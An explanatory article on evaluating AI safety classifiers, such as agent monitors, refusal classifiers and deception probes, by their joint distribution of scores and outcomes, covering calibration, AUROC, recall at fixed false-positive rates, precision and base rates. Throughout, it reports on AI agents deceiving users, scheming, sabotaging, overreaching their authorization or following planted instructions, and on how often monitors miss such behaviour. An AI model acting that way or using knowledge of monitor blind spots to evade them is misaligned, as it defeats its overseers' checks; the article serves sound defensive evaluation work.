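# Evaluating AI safety classifiers through their full joint distribution with outcomes

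## Safety classifiers, their scores and their outcomes

A safety classifier is a system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal states for harm or misconduct. AI companies run safety classifiers alongside their products to stop dangerous requests and reckless actions, and researchers build them to test whether they would catch a model that misbehaves on purpose. Some are language models instructed to flag harm or misconduct, and others are small statistical models trained on labelled examples.

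Safety classifiers are named for what they do. A *monitor* checks the work of an AI agent, a model that acts for its user by running commands or calling software tools, and raises an alarm when the agent does something it should not. Many monitors take only the agent's actions as input, but a monitor can also read the reasoning that the agent writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better. A *refusal classifier* screens conversations between users and a model and blocks those that would give dangerous help. A *deception detector* estimates whether a model is lying to or misleading its user. Many deception detectors use the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while it processes text.

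Every safety classifier gives each case a *score*, written f. Someone chooses a *threshold*, and the classifier flags the cases whose score reaches it. Each case also has an *outcome*, written x, which is 1 if the case really was harmful and 0 if it was not. Evaluating a classifier means comparing scores with outcomes over many cases, and evaluators disagree about how much of that comparison they need to report.

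### A working example of each

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses a refusal classifier against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two stages. A linear probe, essentially a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, scores every exchange as the model writes its reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate language model also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the language model's logit. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so it can be any number, positive or negative. The outcome is whether the exchange contains harmful content that calls for a refusal.

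The developers set the threshold so that the classifier flags a chosen share of ordinary conversations, rather than deriving it from what the scores mean. In most of their comparisons, that share is 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the finished system flagged 0.05% of queries. That rate covers harmful and harmless queries together, so it measures how often high scores occur, not how often they are wrong. The share of harmless queries flagged could be about 0.05%, if every flag was a mistake, or much lower, if most were right.

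Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer. In its auto mode, a monitor approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, describes a monitor whose score has only two values. A language model answers yes or no when asked whether to block an action, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning at length before it gives a verdict. Because the score has no intermediate values, the developers set the threshold through the wording of the instructions. An action counts as harmful if it goes beyond what the user authorized, for example if a user asks the agent to clean up old branches of a code repository and it deletes branches on the remote server.

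Anthropic tested this monitor on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. The monitor blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. The quick yes-or-no stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The company gathered the two sets separately, so the ratio of 52 to 10,000 does not measure how often agents overreach.

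Anthropic later gave people the same test. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among the usual approval requests, and 143 of them blocked it. The monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Both figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many harmless ones the testers or the monitor would have blocked.

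Other monitors score how suspicious an agent's behavior is. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) had language models read records of agents at work and score each one from 1 to 10. They found that this scale clearly beat a yes-or-no answer when false alarms had to be rare. In half of their test cases the agent had completed a secret malicious task, which a program confirmed by inspecting the results of the run. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 and instructs its monitors to treat the score as the probability that the run contains something unethical, though the scores may not behave like probabilities.

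*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a deception detector for AI agents that handle everyday tasks such as email and online shopping. The researchers fed records of finished runs through an openly available language model and trained a probe on its activations to recognise false claims about what the agent had done. The probe scores each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote, and the run's score is the highest token score. Another AI model determined the outcome by comparing what the agent reported to its user with the log of what had happened.

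The test set held 37 runs with a false report and 295 without. The detector caught 7 of the 37 at a threshold that 1% of neutral turns exceed, and 21 at a threshold that 2% exceed. Those percentages are measured per turn, and a run in this benchmark has 16 turns on average, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be well above 1% or 2%.

Deception detectors also differ in how the outcome is defined. Zhang and colleagues look only at whether a report misleads, regardless of the agent's intent. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to find "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself believes to be false, so a true but misleading statement does not count. The probes give scores between 0 and 1, but the researchers often ask the model whether it answered truthfully, supply "yes" and then "no" as its reply, and take the difference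 between the two probe scores. This difference can be negative, so it can't be read as a probability.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, likewise count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. The paper also shows how much the share of lies a probe catches can depend on the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the same kind of probe caught 73.2%.

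### An example with 1,000 exchanges

The measures are easiest to define with a small example. Suppose a refusal classifier gives only three different scores and has scored 1,000 exchanges, 80 of them harmful.

| Score (f) | Harmful (x = 1) | Harmless (x = 0) | All exchanges | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 792 | 800 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 30 | 120 | 150 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 42 | 8 | 50 | 84% |
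| All scores | 80 | 920 | 1,000 | 8% |

The six counts of harmful and harmless exchanges at each of the three scores contain all the information in the table. Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the *joint distribution* of scores and outcomes, p(f, x), which is the share of exchanges with each combination of the two. For example, harmful exchanges with a score of 0.9 make up 0.042 of the total. The right-hand totals give the marginal distribution p(f), the share of exchanges at each score, and the bottom row gives the marginal distribution p(x), the share with each outcome. The share that is harmful, p(x = 1), is called the *base rate* or prevalence, and is 8% here.

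A real classifier may give thousands of different scores. The table then has thousands of rows, most of them nearly empty, but the definitions stay the same.

### From score to outcome

A reviewer who opens an exchange knows its score and wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. The rows give the answer: 1% at a score of 0.05, 20% at 0.4 and 84% at 0.9. These rates form the distribution p(x | f), where the bar means "given". Multiply them by the share of exchanges at each score, which is 80%, 15% and 5%, and the joint distribution comes back:

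p(f, x) = p(x | f) · p(f)

For harmful exchanges at 0.9, the product is 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.042, as in the table. Murphy and Winkler (1987), who developed the scheme for weather forecasts, call this the *calibration–refinement factorization* in *A general framework for forecast verification*.

*Calibration* is how closely a classifier's scores, read as probabilities, match the share of cases at each score that are harmful. The example classifier is not well calibrated, because its scores are too high in every row. Only 1% of exchanges that score 0.05 are harmful, 20% of those that score 0.4, and 84% of those that score 0.9. The *expected calibration error* (ECE), a common summary, averages these gaps, weighting each by its share of cases. Here it is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.065. With a continuous score, the analyst first sorts cases into bins, then compares the average score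 in each bin with the bin's harm rate.

Bad calibration is easy to fix when the outcomes are already known. Renaming the three scores 0.01, 0.20 and 0.84 would make the classifier perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 exchanges without moving any of them to a different row. A classifier that gave every exchange a score of 0.08, the base rate, would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless to the reviewer because it would not distinguish one exchange from another.

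Such a classifier lacks *refinement*, the extent to which the scores sort cases into groups whose true harm rates lie near 0 or 1. (Murphy and Winkler use the word for p(f) itself, and forecasters use a related term, resolution, for the ability to sort cases into groups with different harm rates.) The example classifier separates cases well at both ends of its score range. It does worse in the middle row, where 150 exchanges share a harm rate of 20%, which is too high to ignore but too low to justify blocking them all automatically.

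The *Brier score* measures calibration and refinement together. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so a harmful exchange with a score of 0.9 contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and a harmless one with the same score contributes 0.81. A lower Brier score is better. The example classifier has a Brier score of 0.0461, against 0.0736 for the one that always gives 0.08. The 0.0461 is the sum of 0.0075 from miscalibration and 0.0386 from imperfect refinement. Replacing each score with the observed rate of harm at that score would remove the 0.0075. To reduce the 0.0386, more than 60% of which comes from the middle row, the developers would have to build a classifier that better separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

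### From outcome to score

To find out whether the classifier scores harmful and harmless exchanges differently, a developer starts from the outcome and reads down the columns.

| Score (f) | Share of the 80 harmful exchanges | Share of the 920 harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 86.1% |
| 0.4 | 37.5% | 13.0% |
| 0.9 | 52.5% | 0.9% |

These columns are p(f | x), and together with the base rate they rebuild the same joint distribution:

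p(f, x) = p(f | x) · p(x)

For harmful exchanges at 0.9, the product is 0.525 × 0.08 = 0.042, as before. This is the *likelihood–base-rate factorization*. Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann (2003) criticize this use of "likelihood" in *A note on the use of the word 'likelihood'*, because statisticians since the 1920s have used the word for the probability of the data under a model as the model's parameters vary. Here it means only p(f | x).

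*Discrimination* is how differently the classifier scores harmful and harmless cases. If it had no discrimination, the two columns would be identical. In the example, a score of 0.9 is about 60 times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones, a score of 0.4 is about three times as common, and a score of 0.05 is much rarer among harmful exchanges. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (Kubo, Den and Ishii, 2017) applies the scheme to solar flare warnings and sorts the attributes in the same way, grouping p(f | x) with discrimination and p(x | f) with calibration and resolution.

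The two factorizations contain the same information, but a change of setting affects them differently. Suppose the classifier moves to a service where harmful exchanges are a tenth as common but the exchanges of each kind are otherwise similar. The columns stay the same because each describes only one kind of exchange, while the rows change because each mixes both kinds, so a score of 0.9 would no longer mean an 84% chance of harm.

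### Choosing a threshold

A threshold turns the three scores into two verdicts, block or allow. *Recall*, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. Each threshold gives a pair of these two rates, called an *operating point*. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

| Threshold | Exchanges flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
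|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 42 of 80, or 52.5% | 8 of 920, or 0.87% | 42 of 50, or 84% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 72 of 80, or 90% | 128 of 920, or 13.9% | 72 of 200, or 36% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4 catches 30 more harmful exchanges but also flags 120 more harmless ones. The table doesn't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) notes that a classifier can have high precision but low recall, so that it is right about nearly everything it flags but misses most of the harm, or high recall but low precision, so that it catches nearly all the harm but raises many false alarms.

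Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when harm is rare. At a threshold of 0.4, the example classifier judges 864 of 1,000 exchanges correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would get 920 right.

Researchers often choose a false-positive rate first, then set the threshold to match it. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, formalizes this procedure. Each monitor scores a set of harmless runs, and the researchers set its threshold so that only a small share α of those runs score above it. The best monitor is the one that then flags the largest share of malicious runs. They fix the rate first because the people who review flagged runs have limited time.

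Weather forecasters use other names for the same quantities. They call true positives hits and false positives false alarms, as *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) sets out, and their hit rate is recall. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists that maintains a guide to these measures, distinguishes two terms that are easy to confuse. The false alarm *rate* is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, which is the false-positive rate. The false alarm *ratio* is the share of flagged cases that are harmless, which is one minus precision. At a threshold of 0.9 in the example, the rate is 0.87% and the ratio is 16%.

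Researchers can describe a classifier without choosing a threshold by plotting its recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

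The example allows a direct count. There are 80 × 920 = 73,600 ways to pair a harmful exchange with a harmless one.

- Each of the 42 harmful exchanges at 0.9 outscores the 912 harmless ones below it and ties with 8, which makes 42 × 916 = 38,472.
- Each of the 30 at 0.4 outscores 792 and ties with 120, which makes 30 × 852 = 25,560.
- Each of the 8 at 0.05 ties with 792, which makes 8 × 396 = 3,168.

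The total is 67,200, which divided by 73,600 gives 0.913. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so renaming them 1, 2 and 3 would not change it. Nor would a change in the base rate, provided the two columns stayed the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.7% for their best probe on simulated sabotage, which means that a sabotage step outscored an innocent step in roughly 987 of every 1,000 comparisons. The detector of Zhang and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.979, and it caught 7 of 37 false reports at its strictest threshold.

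### Precision and the base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate come from the columns, and precision comes from the rows. The base rate links them. Write r for recall, q for the false-positive rate and π for the base rate. Out of all cases, a share rπ is harmful and flagged, and a share q(1 − π) is harmless and flagged. Precision is the harmful part of the flagged total:

precision = rπ / (rπ + q(1 − π))

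The formula for precision is Bayes' theorem applied to flags. In the example, at a threshold of 0.9, rπ is 0.525 × 0.08 = 0.042 and q(1 − π) is 0.0087 × 0.92 = 0.008. Precision is therefore 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.008) = 84%, as in the table.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, expresses the same formula in odds, which makes it easier to calculate mentally. The odds that a flagged case is harmful equal the odds before the flag, π / (1 − π), times the ratio r / q. In the example, the odds before the flag are 80 to 920 and the ratio is about 60, so the odds after the flag are about 5.25 to 1, which again gives a precision of 84%. If only 1% of exchanges were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 38%. At that base rate, a classifier needs a ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be correct.

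The formula holds exactly within one set of cases. Using the same recall and false-positive rate for a new set assumes that they stay the same, and they may not. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested the formula with a single detector on three pools of economic data. In two pools, positive cases were common (100% and 82%), and the detector's precision averaged 0.955. In the third, only 10.5% of cases were positive, and precision was 0.183. The formula predicted 0.177, using that pool's own recall and base rate and a false-positive rate worked out from the detector's design. Treating precision as a fixed property of the detector would have given a prediction of 0.955.

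### The question in dispute

Each measure above can be computed from the joint distribution but is not enough on its own to recover it. People disagree about what an evaluation of a safety classifier should report and what justifies calling one classifier better than another.

One position is that a single number is enough, either the AUROC or the recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because what matters is how well the classifier separates harmful cases from harmless ones. A second is that evaluators should report the whole joint distribution, because any single number leaves out differences that some user of the classifier will care about. The third is that a classifier is as good as the decisions people make with it, so evaluators should weigh the damage from each missed harm against the damage from each false alarm and compare the totals.

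## The case for one number: AUROC, or recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Researchers who judge a safety classifier by one number usually use either the AUROC or the recall at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. Neither measures whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. The AUROC summarizes the whole ROC curve, while recall at a fixed false-positive rate is one point on it.

### Why researchers choose AUROC

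Classifiers score on different scales, so a threshold that suits one can be meaningless for another. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) had this problem in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* when comparing five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three probes used logistic regression, which gives scores centered on zero. The other two used the difference between the model's average activations on two kinds of text, which gives scores that are not centered on zero. No single threshold works for all five, and a threshold chosen on familiar text may not suit unfamiliar text. Bajwa and Poesio therefore chose the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, and argued that order is what matters in monitoring.

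Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) give the same reason in *Just Ask Jev*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. Its median AUROC was 0.886 over the 31 benchmarks that allowed a standard yes-or-no question. A probability threshold that worked on one benchmark did not carry over to the next, because Jev's average probability did not match each benchmark's share of failures. A measure tied to a threshold of 0.5 would have mixed this fault with the quality of the ranking. To correct for it, the researchers keep the ranking and choose a threshold from ten labelled cases.

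### ROC geometry and what leaves the curve unchanged

A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from above every score, where both rates are zero. Each harmful case that the threshold passes moves the curve up, and each harmless case moves it to the right. In the example of 1,000 exchanges, the curve runs from the origin to a false-positive rate of 0.87% and a recall of 52.5%, then to 13.9% and 90%, and finally to 100% on both. The slope of each stretch is the share of harmful exchanges with that score divided by the share of harmless exchanges with it. It is about 60 on the first stretch, 3 on the second and 0.1 on the last.

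The area under the curve is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case outscores a randomly chosen harmless one. When the threshold is the score of one harmless case, recall is the share of harmful cases that score higher. Averaging that share over every harmless case gives the share of all harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful case scores higher, with ties counting half.

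Rescaling the scores doesn't change the AUROC as long as it preserves their order, because every comparison between a harmful and a harmless case stays the same. Rounding can change the AUROC because it creates ties. If a developer merged the scores of 0.4 and 0.9 in the example into a single "flag", the AUROC would fall from 0.913 to 0.880.

The base rate doesn't affect the AUROC because each axis of the ROC curve describes only harmful or only harmless cases. Suppose the example had ten times as many harmless exchanges, with the same mix of scores. The number of pairs would rise from 73,600 to 736,000, and the number in which the harmful exchange scores higher would rise from 67,200 to 672,000, so the AUROC would still be 0.913. An uninformative detector scores 0.5 at any base rate, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out. Researchers can therefore compare results from test sets with very different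 shares of harmful cases. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) gives this as a reason to use the AUROC in medicine, but adds that the same property makes it insensitive to precision.

This second invariance covers the balance between harmful and harmless cases but not the mix of cases within each kind. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on two unfamiliar datasets, one of 54 examples and one of 742. Their best probe overall had an AUROC of 0.974 on the small set and 0.706 on the large one. Its AUROC on the two combined was 0.722 because the large set supplied most of the examples. If the sizes had been reversed, the same probe would have had a far higher combined AUROC.

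### Finding out whether a signal exists

A researcher who isn't building an alarm may still want to know whether a model's activations differ at all when it lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) studied this question in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, using AUROC as their main measure because it needs no threshold. They trained probes on direct fabrications and tested them on a different kind of lie, in which a model denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. At a threshold of 0.5, a logistic regression probe caught at most 1% of these lies. Its AUROC was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, so an honest answer outscored a lie in about 86 of every 100 pairs. The activations did carry information about lying, though the probe's scores ran in the wrong direction, and recall alone would not have shown this.

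The AUROC also works with very few cases. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a tool that questions a language model and grades its safety from 0 to 100. To check that the grades respond to safety at all, they compared ordinary models with altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. At each of three model sizes, ten runs of each kind gave 100 pairs. With the strongest local models doing the questioning and grading, the AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00. A 1% false-positive rate would be meaningless here because each ordinary run is 10% of its group. For the same reason, Bajwa and Poesio leave recall at that rate blank for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless examples.

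### A budget for false alarms

The case for recall at a fixed false-positive rate starts from the burden of false alarms, each of which takes up a reviewer's time or blocks a user who did nothing wrong. If a company's agents complete 100,000 harmless tasks a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 1,000 false alarms and a rate of 20% produces 20,000. Doctors face the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus, objects that ranking measures such as the AUROC do not show this burden.

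If reviewers can handle only a 1% false-positive rate, the usable part of the ROC curve is the leftmost hundredth of its width, which can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A classifier that caught nothing below a 1% false-positive rate and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99. In the example of 1,000 exchanges, about 90% of the area under the curve lies to the right of a false-positive rate of 13.9%. The only threshold lower than the one that gives this rate flags every exchange.

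Like the AUROC, recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate, because it uses the same two columns of the joint distribution. It also doesn't change under an order-preserving rescaling, because the threshold moves with the scores. The only advantage of the AUROC that it gives up is not having to choose an operating point.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold so that 1% of 2,160 harmless conversations, about 22, score above it. This requires no harmful examples, so a company can set the threshold before it knows what misconduct will look like.

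The 1% in this procedure is exact only for those 2,160 conversations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets the threshold on one group of harmless cases, measures false alarms on another, and allows for the chance that the first group is unrepresentative. The simplest version sets the threshold at the highest score in the first group. That threshold is too low if the group contains none of the top-scoring 5% of harmless cases. With m independent cases, the chance of this is 0.95 to the power m, which drops below 5% once m reaches 59. With at least 59 harmless cases, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 5% of new ones will exceed the threshold, provided the new cases resemble the old.

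### Equal areas, opposite rankings

Two classifiers with the same AUROC can differ greatly at the left edge. Suppose classifier A gives 80% of harmful cases a score that only 1% of harmless cases reach, and scores the remaining 20% no differently from the remaining harmless cases. Classifier B gives 99% of harmful cases a high score, but it gives the same score to 20% of harmless cases and cannot tell them apart. A's ROC curve rises steeply to a recall of 80% and then flattens. B's rises in a gentler line to 99% and then flattens. For a curve made of two straight lines, the area is (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2 at the corner:

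- For A, it is (1 + 0.80 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.895.
- For B, it is (1 + 0.99 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.895.

| False-positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 99% |

(Where the rate falls between two thresholds, the table assumes that the operator flags tied cases at random until the budget runs out.)

The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 17%. A company that blocks users based on one classifier would want A, which catches sixteen times as many harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. A company that sends flagged cases to a slower and better classifier might want B, because A would fail to pass on a fifth of the harmful cases. Neither company could choose between A and B using the AUROC.

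Anthropic's test of the monitor in Claude Code provides a real example of such a pair. The quick yes-or-no stage alone misses less than the full monitor but raises far more false alarms. If the ordinary actions were all harmless, the same formula gives the quick stage an AUROC of about 0.92 and the full monitor about 0.91. Choosing by AUROC would therefore have meant keeping the quick stage alone, which interrupts ordinary work about twenty times as often.

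### Where published results part

Zhang and colleagues compared their deception detector with a combined detector that looks for concealment and evasive wording as well as false claims. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.943, against 0.979 for the original. At a 1% false-positive rate, the combined detector caught 17.9% of deceptive runs and the original caught 18.9% of false reports, which was seven runs each. Recall was 35.9% and 56.8% at a 2% false-positive rate, and 74.4% and 100% at 5%. The difference in AUROC therefore corresponds to no practical difference in recall at 1%, but to a gap of 26 percentage points at 5%.

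Those false-positive rates are per turn, and Gao gives the standard conversion to whole runs. If each of the n turns in a harmless run independently has probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in the run is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an average run of 16 turns, 1% per turn becomes about 15% per run and 2% becomes about 28%. Turns in the same run are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figures may be lower.

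Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC in their main results and recall at a 1% false-positive rate in an appendix. On unfamiliar deception data, their five probes had AUROCs between 0.571 and 0.722 and caught only 1.8% to 7.5% of deceptive answers at that rate. The table compares pairs of their probes on four tests. To combine activations or scores across a text, "last token" uses only the final token, "mean" averages over all tokens, and "attention" learns which tokens to weight most.

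| Test | Probe | AUROC | Recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, familiar data | Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 | 68.4% |
| | Difference of means, mean | 0.962 | 39.8% |
| High-stakes conversations, unfamiliar data | Logistic regression, mean | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| | Logistic regression, attention | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Agreement with false claims, unfamiliar data | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 20.0% |
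| | Logistic regression, attention | 0.861 | 5.0% |
| Deception, unfamiliar data | Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| | Logistic regression, attention | 0.685 | 5.5% |

In the first test, AUROC differs by 0.006 and recall by nearly 29 points. In the second and fourth, the probe with the lower AUROC has the higher recall. Some of these differences rest on few cases. The deception set has 398 deceptive answers, so 3.3% and 5.5% are about 13 and 22 answers, and the threshold depends on only about four honest answers. The high-stakes set is nearly four times as large, and the probe with the lower AUROC catches about 109 conversations there, compared with about 76 for the other probe.

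Bajwa and Poesio tested whether logistic regression detects high-stakes conversations better than the difference of means, and concluded from the AUROC that it does. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate supports this conclusion more clearly than the AUROC does, because every logistic regression probe beats every difference-of-means probe on the unfamiliar set. The reversals affect only the choice among the logistic regression probes.

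*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal between probes and language models instructed to do the same job. Averaged over six test sets, the probes had higher AUROC than the instructed Llama-3.1-8B but lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. At the 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%.

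Gao's results are the most dramatic, but they partly reflect a very cautious threshold. One monitor, tested on the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.957 and a recall of 64.2% at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Gao set that threshold using only 69 harmless cases, and just 0.7% of harmless test cases exceeded it. With more harmless cases, Gao could have lowered the threshold and raised recall.

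Another of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. It predicted whether an agent that had just read a document or message containing a planted malicious instruction would carry the instruction out. The agent made up to ten attempts at each task. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold must stay above the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every task, which is harder. Part of the gap between the two results comes from switching from attempts to tasks, and the rest comes from the shape of the ROC curve.

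Gao also produced a reversal deliberately, by retraining a monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request. The retraining maximized only the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0 and 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms became rarer. This *partial* area is a compromise between the two measures because it covers a range of operating points, but only ones an operator might use. The evidence for it here is thin, because Gao had already seen the test results when choosing the method, and a version aimed at a 5% false-positive rate cut recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

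### The choice of rate

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can also hide a reversal, because someone has to choose the rate. Feng and colleagues trained their monitors on a deliberately narrow set of harmful conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of misconduct that the set left out, including scheming and lies about failed tool calls. Their basic monitor is a *guard model*, a language model they trained to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. They combined it with two measures of how unusual a conversation is: perplexity, which is high when the text is hard for a language model to predict, and the distance between the conversation's activations and those of harmless training conversations. The table gives average recall over the seven kinds of misconduct.

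| Monitor | Recall at 0.5% | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

A different monitor has the highest recall at each false-positive rate. (In their main results, Feng and colleagues give slightly higher figures at 1% for the last two monitors, 44.8% and 45.7%, in the same order.) At 0.5%, the three combined monitors are within about one percentage point of each other and the threshold depends on about 11 harmless conversations, so their order may be due to chance. At 2%, the monitor with distance leads by six points. A developer who saw only the 1% column would choose the monitor with both measures and, if reviewers could handle twice as many false alarms, would lose those six points.

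The average over the seven kinds of misconduct hides even larger differences. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guard model alone caught 82.7% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user and none of those in which it wrote insecure code. An AUROC over all seven kinds would have hidden these differences too.

Neither AUROC nor recall at a fixed false-positive rate gives the precision, which depends on the base rate, or shows whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also depends on that rate staying the same after the threshold is set, but thresholds that Gao intended to give a 10% false-positive rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20% in the test with planted instructions.

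### Whether a benchmark has to model a deployment

Researchers who use the AUROC reply that their benchmarks serve a different purpose. Moustafa and colleagues accept that a lie detector in real use needs a strict limit on false positives, because these would penalize honest answers. They leave that to later work, since their aim is to learn how models represent lies. For that purpose, a threshold would add an arbitrary choice unrelated to the representation.

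McKenzie and colleagues have a reply that applies to deployment itself. They concede that their probe, with 43% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, is unsuitable as a standalone monitor wherever false positives directly affect users. But they propose it as a first filter, where a false positive leads only to a second check by a larger model, and they consider false-positive rates of 20% to 40% acceptable for that use. In their own two-stage system, the second model reviews the cases whose probe scores lie closest to the median, so the middle of the ranking matters more than the top. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be the wrong measure for such a filter. AUROC is more suitable, although recall at the filter's own false-positive rate would be more direct.

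Gao accepts much of this. Gao considers a good ranking on held-out data enough to show that a model's activations contain information about some behavior. To show that a monitor works as an alarm, a researcher must also fix a threshold on independent harmless cases, measure the resulting false alarms and state their consequences. By that standard, the AUROC is sufficient for the question that Moustafa and colleagues ask. It does not support Bajwa and Poesio's broader argument that ranking is what matters in monitoring, because on unfamiliar conversations their best-ranking probe, with an AUROC of 0.774, catches only about one high-stakes case in twenty at a 1% false-positive rate.

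## The case for reporting the whole joint distribution

The argument against judging forecasts by one number goes back to a dispute about tornado forecasts. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of experimental forecasts. He had predicted, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favored a tornado, and he reported success rates mostly above 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results in one table.

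| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast of no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts had a recall of 55%, a false-positive rate of 2.6% and a precision of 28%.

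Critics soon proposed better scores. Gilbert subtracted the hits expected from random forecasting, then divided the remaining hits by the sum of the remaining hits, the misses and the false alarms, and got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false-positive rate from recall and got 0.523. Adding one to Peirce's score and halving the result gives 0.76, the AUROC of Finley's yes-or-no forecasts. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used another formula and got 0.142. Readers who have the four counts can calculate all three scores, but they can't recover the counts from any one score. Doolittle doubted that any single number could be right for a problem with three or more kinds of event.

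A single number is also easy to misread. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, gives Finley's tornado forecasts an odds ratio of about 45 and interprets this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. The odds were actually 28 to 72, but a reader would need the counts to catch the mistake. The odds ratio divides those odds by the odds of a tornado when none was forecast, 23 to 2,680.

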